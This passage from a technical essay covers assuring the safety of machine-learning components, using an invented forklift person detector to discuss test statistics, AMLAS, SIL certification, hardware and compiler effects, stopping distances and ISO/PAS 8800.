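The assumption of independence is the larger problem, as the team's own examples show. The detector missed a person bending down to tie a shoe, and another whose body was mostly hidden behind a box. Tying a shoe takes much longer than capturing nine images, so the detector may well miss the same person nine times for the same reason. Kurzidem and colleagues therefore added a conventional motion detector as a fallback. It can detect a person walking up to the arm, but not somebody who is already there and keeps still.

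A detector can meet the forklift's requirement of 0.26% and still be dangerous for the same reason. Suppose one in 1,000 of the people the truck encounters is kneeling, and the detector never recognises kneeling people but misses everyone else in only 0.15% of images. It then misses people in 0.25% of images overall and passes. But the truck fails to brake in one encounter in 1,000, which is 6,000 times the permitted rate.

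Statisticians have a rough correction for repeated measurements of the same thing. If each encounter provides *m* images and ρ is the correlation between their results, *n* images count as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 30 images per encounter and a correlation of 0.8, 3,000 images from 100 encounters count as about 124. It is simpler and safer to count encounters instead of images, and to vary the person, posture, place and lighting between encounters.

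### How many encounters without a failure

If a detector fails in each encounter with probability *p*, it gets through *n* independent encounters without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The engineers want a test that a detector with an unacceptable *p* would pass at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%, the engineers need 299 encounters without a failure. For 0.1%, they need 2,995, and for the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for Pai's airport signs, about 15,000. The number is close to 3/*p*, where *p* is the failure probability they want to stay below. The test can continue after a single failure, but the engineers then need more encounters, for example 473 instead of 299 for 1%. They have to set the rule for ending the test in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the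 result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck.

The same reasoning applies to failures per hour, where the number of failure-free hours needed is about 3 divided by the rate. Showing that the forklift has fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, the upper limit of SIL 2, takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. One forklift would have to run day and night for 342 years, and 100 forklifts running 6,000 hours a year each would need five years. The detector's share is half of the permitted failures, so proving that share separately takes 6 million hours, or 18 million encounters.

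No manufacturer can stage 18 million encounters, let alone repeat them each time it retrains the detector. Simulation can supply large numbers of encounters, but someone must then show that the detector makes the same mistakes on simulated people as on real ones. Direct testing can therefore rule out a poor detector, but it can't establish the rate required for this forklift.

### The six stages of AMLAS

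A test alone is not enough, so developers also need evidence of how they specified, trained and checked the model. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) organise this work into six stages under the name AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), and each stage contributes one part of an assurance argument. The forklift examples below are invented.

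| Stage | What the developers must produce | Forklift example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component; safety requirements that do not depend on the technology | Recognise anyone in the truck's path from 2 metres away |
| 2. Requirements | Performance and robustness requirements for the model; evidence that they match the safety requirements | At most one failure in 6 million encounters, including in dim light |
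| 3. Data | Justified data requirements; separate data for development, internal tests and verification; a log of how the team obtained them | Images from cameras mounted at the truck's height |
| 4. Learning | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | Reasons for choosing this network and its starting parameters |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that played no part in development; a justification of those data | Encounters staged by a separate team |
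| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions; a check of the hardware and software; integration tests; arrangements for monitoring | Repeat tests on the truck's own computer |

Developers often have to return to earlier stages. If the detector fails in dim light during verification, they may need a stricter requirement in stage 2, more dark images in stage 3 and a new model in stage 4.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a car that has to recognise stop signs. Their first safety requirement is that the detector finds any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of images. This is ambiguous. A detector that never recognises one sign in twenty would pass if the 95% is an average over all images, but fail if it applies to each sign. The other two requirements limit false reports to below 1% of images and errors in the sign's position to 1.2 metres. At 30 images a second, 1% still permits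 a false report about every three seconds, so the car cannot act on single images.

Stage 2 replaces the three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines the share of signs the detector finds, the share of its reports that are correct, and how well its boxes fit the signs, so fewer false reports can make up for missed signs. Paterson and colleagues require developers to show that a model above the threshold meets all three safety requirements, but Kurzidem and colleagues consider the score unsuitable because it hides errors that matter for safety. For the forklift, at least, keeping separate limits on missed people and false stops seems better.

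The data requirements are also demanding. The example lists three or four levels each for rain, fog, glare, ambient light, hidden parts of the sign and damage to the sign, and the data should include every viable combination, of which there are up to 1,728. Showing a failure probability below 1% in each would take more than half a million independent images, so developers have to decide which combinations matter most.

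Formal verification can reduce dependence on samples by proving mathematically that a limited disturbance, such as a certain amount of simulated fog, does not change the network's output for a given image. But the proof applies only to the images developers start from, and Paterson and colleagues note that the methods do not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses.

AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, in which people label the training data. The reactor's controller might instead learn by trial and reward in a simulator. For such components, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) replace the three data sets of stage 3 with plans for training, internal tests and verification in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. The simulator then has to meet the data requirements, so its chemistry must be accurate and it must cover the conditions in which the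 reactor will run. They also expect the model's requirements to overlap more with those of the whole system, because an engineer can seldom judge whether a single control action is safe without knowing which actions follow.

Several teams have applied AMLAS, including to a wildfire alarm, emergency braking for pedestrians, and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. These cases show that developers can follow the method, but they do not show that it reduces accidents. Paterson and colleagues still regard defining precise metrics for the safety requirements as an open question.

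### Test data for the place of use

The formula for 299 encounters assumes that the test encounters are a random sample of those the truck will meet. The formula therefore does not apply to a cold store where people wear hoods if the test took place in a bright warehouse with clean floors. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so the developers have to remove signs that British roads do not have. They also have the harder task of judging whether the camera, weather and roads are similar enough.

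In AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues want the verification data to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, because a model is most likely to fail on those. The failure rate on such data is therefore not the failure rate in use. A manufacturer can estimate the failure rate in use by measuring performance separately in each kind of situation and weighting the results by how often each one occurs at the customer's site.

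Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, turn this idea into a method. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate count of detections and misses for each. With *r* detections and *s* misses, the estimated detection rate is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2),

which starts at 50% when there are no data. A second figure, 2/(*r* + *s* + 2), expresses the uncertainty and falls from 1 towards 0 as data accumulate. If the system is unsure which situation it is in, it divides each result among the possible ones, for instance 0.8 of a miss to rain and 0.2 to dry weather.

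The method can use data from operation as well as from tests. A manufacturer could run the detector on forklifts that still brake by laser scanner, so that nobody depends on the detector while the evidence is collected. The manufacturer could then compare the detector's reports with what people later find in the recordings.

Herd and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with known failure rates in eight situations. After 5,000 observations, the estimates were close to the true values. They then applied the method to YOLOv12, a current object detector, using street scenes from the public BDD100K dataset. The results for people follow.

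| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall rate of 65.3% obscures a much lower rate in fog. With only 22 observations in fog, the true rate there could be anywhere from about 10% to 44%, but even 44% is far below the rate in clear weather. Herd and colleagues treat fog mainly as a reason to collect more data or to restrict where the system operates, though the restriction already seems justified.

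When they recombined the situations, the estimated rate was still 65.3%, because the weights came from the same images. The uncertainty was 21 times as large as for the simple total, and 15 to 25 times as large across the four kinds of object they report. The combined rate depends on the place of use. At a site where a fifth of encounters happen in fog at dawn and the rest in clear daytime weather, it would be about 57%.

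The method depends on correct labels for the situations. When Herd and colleagues wrongly assigned results from clear days to fog, the estimate for fog became too optimistic, and with so few real observations even a small share of wrong labels had a visible effect. They also count each person as an independent trial, although people in the same picture share the same fog, so the 22 observations may amount to fewer than 22 independent trials. Adding conditions creates many more situations with hardly any data, and the result leaves out any situation that nobody thought of.

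### Can a learned detector have a SIL?

A learned detector's misses do not fit well into IEC 61508's division between random and systematic failures. They are systematic, but they do not come from a defect in the code that a programmer could find and remove.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) argues that a SIL can apply anyway. Braband works for the train maker Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certification company TÜV Rheinland. Engineers determine a SIL by considering what happens if the control system fails, and they treat its contents as a black box. The process is therefore the same for relays and a neural network, and only the assessment differs. Because machine learning models are statistical models, Braband and Schäbe would use part of the budget for random failures to cover the model's errors, much like the forklift's engineers did above.

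The published standard advises against using artificial intelligence at SIL 2 and above, but Braband and Schäbe read this advice as referring to AI that corrects faults in a control system. On their reading, it would not apply to an AI that performs the control function itself.

Their worked example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured value. As a low-demand function at SIL 1, it may fail on up to 10% of demands. They allocate half of this 10% to the hardware and half to the model. Half of the model's 5% covers wrong classifications, and the other half covers the chance that the limits estimated from the training sample are wrong.

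The calculation works because Braband and Schäbe assume that the values in both groups are normally distributed. They stress that nobody can take this for granted in a real application, and they challenge other researchers to find a safety argument for points on a plane when the underlying model is unknown. A camera image has about a million dimensions instead of two. They support a SIL for a learned component in principle, but their conditions exclude most of the components that somebody might want one for.

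They also doubt that operating experience could replace analysis of the model. Drawing on earlier work, they put the necessary failure-free operation at 3 million hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The SIL 4 figure agrees with the formula above, while the SIL 1 figure leaves a large margin, since it is ten times what the formula gives for the upper limit of that level. They find such figures hard to reach in practice. The remaining options are to use the model only where its errors are harmless, or to have a simple conventional system check its dangerous decisions.

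Pai's formula is a better argument for numbers, because it gives a frozen network a definite failure probability for any mixture of situations. A number can also turn out to be wrong, which makes it more useful than an assurance that the developers followed a careful process. Without a number, the forklift's manufacturer could not have found that a detector with 98% accuracy fails every 4,300 hours.

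The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the demand mode. A learned camera system that watches the reactor for leaks has to act less than once a year, so at SIL 2 the whole function may fail on up to 1% of demands. If half of that is allotted to the camera system's misses, 598 independent staged leaks without a failure would support the claim. That is a realistic test programme, compared with the forklift's 18 million encounters. However, it is difficult to stage leaks that resemble real ones when the plant may never have had any.

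Opponents of such claims reasonably reply that the number applies only to the mixture of situations in the test, and that nobody can show the mixture is complete. Kurzidem and colleagues go further and consider it impossible to derive definite safety requirements for a model's performance. They prefer to start with an incomplete specification and improve it as they find errors. Their claim is too strong, since Pai's derivation shows that a requirement does follow from the target once the engineers fix their assumptions. But they are right to doubt that such a requirement is definite, because the assumption about independence alone changed the forklift's requirement by a factor of 15,000.

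Paterson and colleagues take the alternative approach, an assurance argument that combines many kinds of evidence. They distinguish safety from reliability and performance because safety depends on the system and its surroundings, so a 2% miss rate may be harmless in a parcel cart but unacceptable in a forklift. The argument can also include evidence that can't be expressed as a failure rate, such as the reasons for choosing the training data. Its weakness is that their method, AMLAS, lets developers set the thresholds, and a well-organised file can make thin evidence look thorough.

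In practice, the two approaches have to be used together, because Braband and Schäbe's budget is meaningless without an argument that the data are representative, and an AMLAS argument needs a derived number as its threshold. Whether a learned component can be assigned a SIL remains in dispute. A SIL also implies that the developers have met the standard's requirements for avoiding systematic failures, and the published edition does not explain how to meet them for a network with millions of trained parameters. The forklift's manufacturer would do better to state the measured failure rate, the situations in which it applies and the confidence in it, and to claim a SIL only for the complete stop function, and only if the assessor accepts the evidence for the detector.

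### Certificates so far

A few products with learned components already have safety certificates, but the certificates often cover less than the word "certified" suggests. The best-documented case is a table saw with a camera system from Altendorf that recognises hands near the blade and lowers the blade under the table within a fraction of a second (IFA, 2024). IFA, the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, tested the system with different skin colours, dirt, tattoos, lighting and hand positions. Each time the saw starts, the blade will not turn until the system has recognised both of the operator's hands.

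According to the trade magazine Furniture Production, the conditions for certification included hand speeds of up to 2 m/s and performance level c. A hand at that speed covers 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so the system has little time to combine images.

The system passed its type examination, and the saw has been sold with it since May 2022. But IFA assessed it as an assistance system rather than a protective device, because a protective device would have to recognise all hands in every work situation, which nobody can prove for a learned component. The conventional blade guard must therefore stay in place. The certificate from the insurers for the woodworking and metalworking industries covers the saw as a whole.

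IFA's criterion is stricter than a SIL or performance level, both of which permit rare failures. Operators also often set the conventional guard wrongly, which is why the insurers were interested in the camera. Still, the decision is sensible for a first product because the guard provides the protection that assessors understand, and the camera can only add to it. The insurers' association, DGUV (2026), has since issued test principles, which apply from February 2026, for systems that tell people from objects by their shape. These refer to DGUV's principles for safety-related assistance systems, which suggests that assistance is still the expected role.

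The Czech company Invanta announces in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its camera sensor NeuraSafe has a certificate for SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. The sensor uses AI to detect people in a danger zone and stops the machine. This would be the closest existing match for the forklift's detector, although that detector needs SIL 2, one level higher. But Invanta does not name the certifying body, explain how the assessors dealt with the network's misses, or specify which lighting, clothing and postures the certificate covers. Without those details, the announcement is weak support for certifying another learned detector.

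Other certificates apply to the developer's organisation. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) completed its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. The certificate covers the management processes at a development centre of the Chinese car maker Dongfeng. A customer can conclude that the centre's processes are suitable, but not that any particular detector is safe.

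For comparison, Sonair's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) covers an ultrasonic sensor that can be part of a SIL 2 function and has to detect people, body parts or objects above a certain size in a protective zone. An assessor can check this with test objects of known dimensions, without defining what a person looks like. Sonair points out in Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* that three-dimensional sensing also covers a crouching worker's head and torso, which a flat scanner beam at leg height can miss. A forklift with such a sensor and no learned component could protect the person leaning out of a rack, but it would still stop for cardboard boxes.

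## Assessing the complete system, including its hardware

The forklift's engineers will usually measure the detector's miss rate on a development computer, using stored images and the network exactly as it came out of training. The forklift itself uses images from its own camera and a version of the network that a compiler has rewritten for a small, cheap chip. Even a correct detection helps only if the controller and brakes stop the forklift in time. A result for the trained model is therefore evidence about only one part of the system, and the assessor also has to examine the camera, the compiled network running on its chip, the controller and the brakes.

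### From the lens to the floor

| Link | What can change the behaviour | Test that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Lens and sensor | Dirt, poor focus, long exposure, a replacement camera | Film the same staged scenes with each camera, clean and dirty |
| Preprocessing | Colour correction, noise reduction, resizing, image compression | Process the same raw images in the old and new way and compare the detections |
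| Trained model | Unfamiliar postures, clothing or lighting | Staged encounters |
| Compression to lower precision | Rounded parameters | Run both versions on the same images and list every person that only one of them finds |
| Compiler and kernels | Reordered sums, faulty operations | Compare intermediate results, one operation at a time |
| Chip | Different arithmetic, slower execution, heat, memory faults | Repeat the tests on the production chip at its highest temperature, and inject faults |
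| Safety controller | Late, repeated or missing messages | Delay, repeat and interrupt the messages |
| Brakes | Wear, slow engagement | Measure stopping distances with worn linings |
| Load and floor | Heavy pallets, slopes, wet concrete | Measure stopping distances with the heaviest load on the worst floor |

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular chip. The chip's maker usually supplies it, so the people who trained the network may never have seen it.

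### The camera and its image processing

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues placed five phones in front of a screen in a dark room. Each phone photographed the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and the same network classified the photos. Its accuracy was similar on all five phones, between 59% and 64%. But for 14–17% of the pictures, it was right with at least one phone and wrong with at least one other.

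To find the cause, they first used two programs to convert the same raw sensor data into images. The network was right on one version and wrong on the other in 14.11% of cases. Saving images at three levels of JPEG quality changed the accuracy by half a percentage point, yet for 7.6% of the images the network was right at some levels and wrong at others. The processors had little effect. When five phones were given identical JPEG files, the answers differed in 0.64% of cases, apparently because two of the phones decoded the files differently. With another file format, there were no differences.

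A camera supplier could therefore change which people the forklift's detector finds by releasing firmware that makes the images look better. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) makes the same point about industrial equipment and recommends treating the whole input path, including buffering and synchronisation, as part of the environment in which the model runs.

The size of the effect will be different on a truck. A classifier that gets about 40% of its photos wrong has many borderline cases, and the network had low confidence on most of the unstable photos. However, Cidon and colleagues found a noticeable group of photos where the network was very confident with one phone and unsure with another. Training on pairs of photos from two phones reduced the instability between them from 7.22% to 3.91%, and using only ten photos per category from the second phone reduced it to 4.22%. Adapting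 to a new camera this way takes few photos, but it means retraining the network, which can cause new errors elsewhere.

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a stop-sign detector and accepts training images from a different camera than the one on the car, because its characteristics are comparable and its resolution is identical. Given the results from the phones, an assessor should also ask for detections from both cameras on the same scenes. As a useful safeguard, the preprocessing in the example can reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that show damage to the sensor, and the car can then go to a safe state.

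### Compression, compilers and chips

To run a network on a small chip, developers often store its parameters as whole numbers from −128 to 127, multiplied by a common scale. If the largest parameter in a layer is about 12.8, the steps are 0.1 wide, and a parameter of 0.04 becomes zero. In 2018, Raghuraman Krishnamoorthi of Google compressed MobileNet, a small image classifier, this way. Its accuracy fell from about 71% to almost nothing with one scale for each layer, but only to about 70% with a separate scale for each channel (a group of parameters within a layer). A larger network, ResNet-50, lost almost no accuracy with either method. Because the loss depends on the network and the method, it has to be measured for the version that goes into the product.

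Even without compression, two chips can get different results from the same parameters, because computers round after each addition. In the common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048, since the format has no 2,049. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore gives 2,048, but adding the two ones first and then the 2,048 gives 2,050. A network adds up thousands of numbers for each result, and the order depends on the chip and compiler. This can change whether a detector reports a person when the score is close to the threshold.

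Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured such differences on chips from five makers. They assembled 100,000 artificial networks from pieces of about 4,000 real ones and gave them random inputs. Of these, 87,840 ran on every chip. The outputs differed from those on an NVIDIA chip by more than a small tolerance for 0.2% of the networks on an AMD chip, 0.4% on Intel, 5.1% on Huawei and 14.1% on Apple.

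Rounding was only one cause. The team found 13 faulty operations on the Huawei platform and 11 on Apple's. One Apple operation, which adds a border to an array, overwrote existing data with corrupted values when the border was too large. Another common operation on Apple's platform silently turned invalid results into zeros. An invalid result should stop the forklift, but the system could treat a zero as an empty aisle.

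Compilers added further differences. Wen and colleagues took 77,291 networks that had agreed on all five platforms and compiled them to run faster. On the Apple and Huawei chips, about 1.1% produced different outputs from their uncompiled versions, and most of these differences were large. Testing the uncompiled network therefore does not establish that the compiled one in the truck will behave the same way.

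These percentages do not measure how many more people a detector would miss, because the networks were artificial, the inputs were random, and a difference beyond the tolerance need not change a detector's answer. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports a much smaller difference for a classifier trained separately on three generations of Apple's dedicated AI hardware. Its accuracy was 90.8% on two of them and 90.7% on the third, a difference of one test image in a thousand, although individual answers can differ even when the scores are equal. The contrast suggests that the software for a chip matters more than its arithmetic, but the two experiments used different parts of Apple's chips and tested different things.

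Language models show larger effects. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, cites an experiment in which a model's accuracy on mathematics problems varied by 9.15% when only the type and number of chips and the batch size changed. With one 16-bit format, 96.6% of the answers diverged between configurations, compared with 2.2% at 32-bit precision. But small differences can grow in a language model because it generates its answer in thousands of steps, each depending on the previous ones, whereas a detector processes each image in a single pass.

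When two chips give different results, it is often unclear which one is wrong, because nobody has written down what the kernel was supposed to compute. Veit proposes a written contract for each kernel, including the permitted inputs, the reference calculation, the tolerance and the test procedure. The tolerance has to be based on the number format and the needs of the application, since a tolerance copied from an existing kernel's measured error would only test the kernel against itself. The test must also be able to catch a flawed kernel that passes basic checks.

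Veit compares this with certification schemes for industrial control systems, where assessors grade products against a common standard. Such contracts would help the forklift's maker buy a chip with known behaviour. They limit numerical errors but not how often the detector misses people, so the maker still has to run the detector's tests on the finished combination of detector and chip.

### When the chip itself fails

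A healthy chip normally repeats its results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a language model's internal values were identical to the last bit in ten runs on the same NVIDIA chip and on different products of the same chip generation, but differed between generations. The forklift's computer can therefore run a simple self-test by processing a stored image every few minutes and comparing the output with the known result, bit by bit. The developers first have to check that every operation they use is repeatable, because Wen and colleagues found one on the AMD chip that produced three different outputs in 10,000 identical runs.

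Silent data corruption occurs when a fault changes a result without any error message. Veit cites Meta's report that it interrupted the training of a language model six times in 54 days on about 16,000 NVIDIA chips. Over roughly 21 million chip-hours, this is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ interruptions per chip-hour. The forklift's engineers allowed 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for the camera, computer and brakes together, so a similar rate would take up more than half of this allowance if every such fault prevented a stop. Most would not, but the count includes only faults that interrupted the training and that Meta traced to this cause. Data-centre rates are also a poor basis for estimating the rate for a small chip in a warehouse, so the figure shows only that the problem is not negligible.

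The harm a fault does depends on where it occurs. If a memory cell flips during the calculation for one image, the truck's filter can usually compensate using the other four images. If the flip changes a stored parameter, the error remains until somebody reloads the network. In the 16-bit format, a single flipped bit can turn a parameter of 0.5 into 32,768. With 8-bit whole numbers, one flip changes a parameter by at most half the range, so compressing the network to 8 bits can make the worst faults milder.

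Chip makers protect memory with error-correcting codes, which store extra bits so that the chip can detect and repair a flipped bit. Some processors also run two cores in lockstep, so that both execute the same instructions and a circuit compares the results. Neither method helps if the network fails to recognise a kneeling worker, because both cores then compute the same wrong result.

Veit also tested a mathematical check for matrix multiplication. To verify that a matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, the computer picks a random vector *r* and compares *Cr* with *A*(*Br*), which takes far fewer steps than multiplying the matrices again. With ten random vectors on an NVIDIA H100, the check took 0.48% of the multiplication time for matrices with 32,768 rows, but 185% for matrices with 1,024 rows, so repeating the smaller multiplication would be faster. The check therefore suits large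 models better than a small image network, at least on fast chips.

### What 60 milliseconds change

A detector can be right but too late. The standard for positioning safeguards on machinery, ISO 13855, has a formula for the minimum distance between a safeguard and a fixed hazard. In the 2024 edition, which Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* summarises, it is

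*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*_DS + *Z*.

*K* is the person's speed, which the standard sets at 1,600 mm/s for walking. *T* is the time from detection until the machine is safe. *D*_DS covers how far part of the body can get past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts, and *Z* covers other effects such as measurement errors and weakening brakes.

If a new model or chip adds 60 ms to *T*, a person walking at 1,600 mm/s comes 1,600 × 0.06 = 96 mm closer before the machine is safe. The protective distance must grow by the same amount, and a robot arm bolted to the floor needs no other correction.

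The forklift also moves towards the person. For moving machines, the 2024 edition adds a term for cases where the person's direction of approach is unknown:

*S*_M = *v*₀*T* − (*d*/2)*t*_m² + (*a*/2)*t*_c².

Here *v*₀ is the truck's speed, *d* its deceleration, *t*_m the braking time, *a* its possible acceleration and *t*_c the response time of the safety control system. The truck drives at its top speed of 1.5 m/s, so *a* is zero, and it brakes at 1 m/s² for 1.5 seconds. We assume that it needs 0.57 seconds to detect a person and start braking.

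| | Before | With 60 ms more |
|---|---|---|
| Total time *T* | 2.07 s | 2.13 s |
| Person's approach, *K* × *T* | 3.31 m | 3.41 m |
| Truck's travel, *S*_M | 1.98 m | 2.07 m |
| Distance before the other supplements | 5.29 m | 5.48 m |

The delay now adds about 186 mm to the distance needed, 96 mm for the person's approach and 90 mm for the truck's. The table shows that the 2-metre distance in the earlier examples is enough only if the person stands still. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, determines whether the maker has to assume that someone is walking towards the truck. According to ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), a machine-specific standard takes precedence over ISO 13855 where the two differ.

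The formula also does not cover people who run, jump or fall, and it applies only to the protection of people aged 14 or over. ISO defines a device's detection capability using specified test pieces, but no single test piece can represent every person. The maker can therefore use the formula to calculate how far away the detector has to recognise people, but not to show that it can recognise them at that distance.

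Even for someone standing still, the delay can matter more than the 90 mm suggests. At 2 metres, the truck has 0.58 seconds before it must brake. In the worst case, its fifth image comes 0.5 seconds after the person appears, and processing it and engaging the brakes takes another 0.07 seconds. With 60 ms more, the fifth image comes too late, so the truck must get its three detections from four images. If the detector misses the person in 0.26% of images, and the misses are independent, the truck fails to get them once in about 25,000 encounters instead of once in 6 million. Many of these failures would only mean braking one image too late and touching the person at about 0.4 m/s, but the truck no longer meets its requirement. To meet it again, the detector has to recognise people from 2.07 metres instead of 2.

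All of this depends on knowing *T*. Pilz explains that the maker may measure the response time ten times and use the highest value. That works for a relay, but a computer that runs several programs may be slow only occasionally. If one response in a hundred takes much longer than the rest, ten measurements will miss the problem about nine times out of ten. Changing chips can also cause unexpected delays. Wen and colleagues note that operations the AI chip does not support may move to the ordinary processor without warning, often making them much slower. A deadline in the safety controller is better protection than more measurements. The controller brakes if the latest result is older than, for example, 100 ms.

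The mechanical parts of the system can matter more than all of this. If the three-tonne truck picks up a 1.5-tonne load and its brakes exert the same force, its deceleration falls to 0.67 m/s² and its braking distance grows from 1.1 to 1.7 metres. On a 3% downward slope, the braking distance becomes 3 metres, so the truck would hit a person 2 metres away even if the detector recognised the person immediately.

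### Three sources of error in one specification

Engineers have traditionally treated a weak detector, a programming mistake and a broken chip as separate problems with separate standards. ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers all three together. Its scope, as reproduced by BSI, is undesired vehicle behaviour due to output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. The specification does not apply to forklifts, but forklift makers can borrow its approach.

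The draft builds on two existing standards, according to its introduction (ISO, 2024). It adapts parts of ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to cover functions that are inadequate even though nothing is broken.

| Source of error | Forklift example | Main treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Output insufficiency | The network learned from too few images of kneeling people | Better data and tests, limits on use, other sensors |
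| Systematic error | The truck's software swaps the red and blue channels of the image | Controlled development, reviews, comparison with the development version |
| Random hardware error | A memory fault changes a parameter | Failure rates, error correction, self-tests |

All of these can lead to the same missed person, so the engineers cannot tell from the miss alone what to repair.

According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 covers the complete vehicle function and all conventional parts. Hawkins lists the requirements that connect the two standards. Developers must meet ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and ordinary systematic faults. They must identify the differences between the development computer and the target hardware and evaluate how these affect safety. They must test the AI components both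 alone and after integration, then confirm that the AI system meets its safety requirements within the larger system. If it meets them only under some conditions, they must report this to the team responsible for the larger system.

The specification is weaker on the first step, setting measurable safety targets for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for assuming that somebody has already derived these targets from the acceptable risk of the vehicle, which is not the case for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) similarly objects that the specification requires a traceable link between the safety of the system and that of the AI but gives no specific method for making one. The forklift's manufacturer had to derive its own target of one failure in 6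 million encounters.

Combining the three sources in practice also seems harder than listing them together. Hawkins's worked example, which BSI published to show how to apply the specification, deals only with output insufficiencies and assumes somebody else handles faults in the hardware and the software platform. ISO has listed the specification for revision since February 2026.

### Certifying the parts or the whole truck

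A supplier who sells the same detector to twenty truck makers would rather have an assessor examine it once. The supplier knows how it was trained, can correct its faults and may not want to show the training data to every customer. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence several products can share is valuable because certification is expensive mainly due to engineering work such as failure analysis, compiler qualification, fault injection and audits, but it gives no measured savings. Certificates that several products can share already exist for conventional parts. In 2025, for example, SGS-TÜV Saar certified a processor core with lockstep and error correction for ASIL D, the highest grade for road vehicles.

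Assessing only complete systems also becomes impractical as the number of variants grows. With three cameras, four chips and five truck models, there are 60 possible products but only 12 parts. There are even more combinations inside the computer. Veit calculates that testing 100 kernels with even a modest selection of software versions, number formats and other settings involves 90,000 combinations.

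The reason to assess the whole truck is that components certified separately can fail when combined. For example, a camera might be certified for dim light, which it handles by exposing each image for 50 ms, while the detector is certified on sharp images. In a dim aisle, a person crossing at 1.6 m/s moves 80 mm during the exposure and appears as a blur. The detector was never trained on such blur, so the truck fails to detect the person even though both certificates are correct.

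Nolte and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty blamed on AI comes from the open environment in which a vehicle operates, and would exist with conventional software too. An assessment limited to the AI component can miss this source of difficulty. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), for example, set out how to assess machine learning on ships and offshore units but exclude its integration into a larger system, so a good result under them does not show whether the integration is sound.

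Industry has long used a compromise in which an assessor certifies the component for stated assumptions of use, and the integrator, who builds it into a product, has to show that the product satisfies them. ISO 26262 uses the term "safety element out of context" for a component developed this way, and under IEC 61508 the supplier provides a safety manual. A certificate for the forklift's detector might include such assumptions.

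| Assumption in the certificate | What the truck maker has to check |
|---|---|
| The named camera, with fixed firmware and an exposure of at most 10 ms | Parts list and settings; the exposure in the darkest aisle |
| Camera height between 1.6 and 2.0 metres | Measurements on each truck model, with the mast raised and lowered |
| At least 100 lux at floor level | Light measurements at the customer's site, including at night |
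| The supplied compiled network on the named chip | File checksum and chip version; repeat tests on the truck |
| The controller brakes if no result arrives within 100 ms | Interruption and delay tests |
| At most three encounters an hour | Counts from the customer's site |

The compromise works only if somebody can check the assumptions. An assumption of "adequate lighting" transfers the risk to the truck maker without giving a measurable limit. Some assumptions also depend on conditions the truck maker does not control. The warehouse operator decides when to replace a failed lamp, so the operating instructions have to state the minimum light level, or the truck has to measure the light itself and slow down when there is too little. If one assumption does not hold, the certificate no longer supports the claim for that truck, and the maker needs new evidence or a different design.

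The compromise is harder to apply to a learned component than to a relay. A relay's assumptions are a short list of voltages, currents and temperatures. The detector's list should also include the kinds of clothing, postures and backgrounds in its test data, and nobody can be sure the list contains everything the network depends on. The truck maker therefore has to repeat some of the detection tests in the finished product, even if the supplier's file is perfect.

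### Integration tests and what they miss

The easiest first test is to compare the development version with the one on the truck's computer. The engineers run the same stored images through both and examine every image on which they disagree. To find the cause, they can compare the results layer by layer, as Wen and colleagues did, until they reach the first operation whose results differ. This test finds errors from compression, compilers and kernels, but not errors that both versions share. It also doesn't test the lens and sensor, because stored images bypass them.

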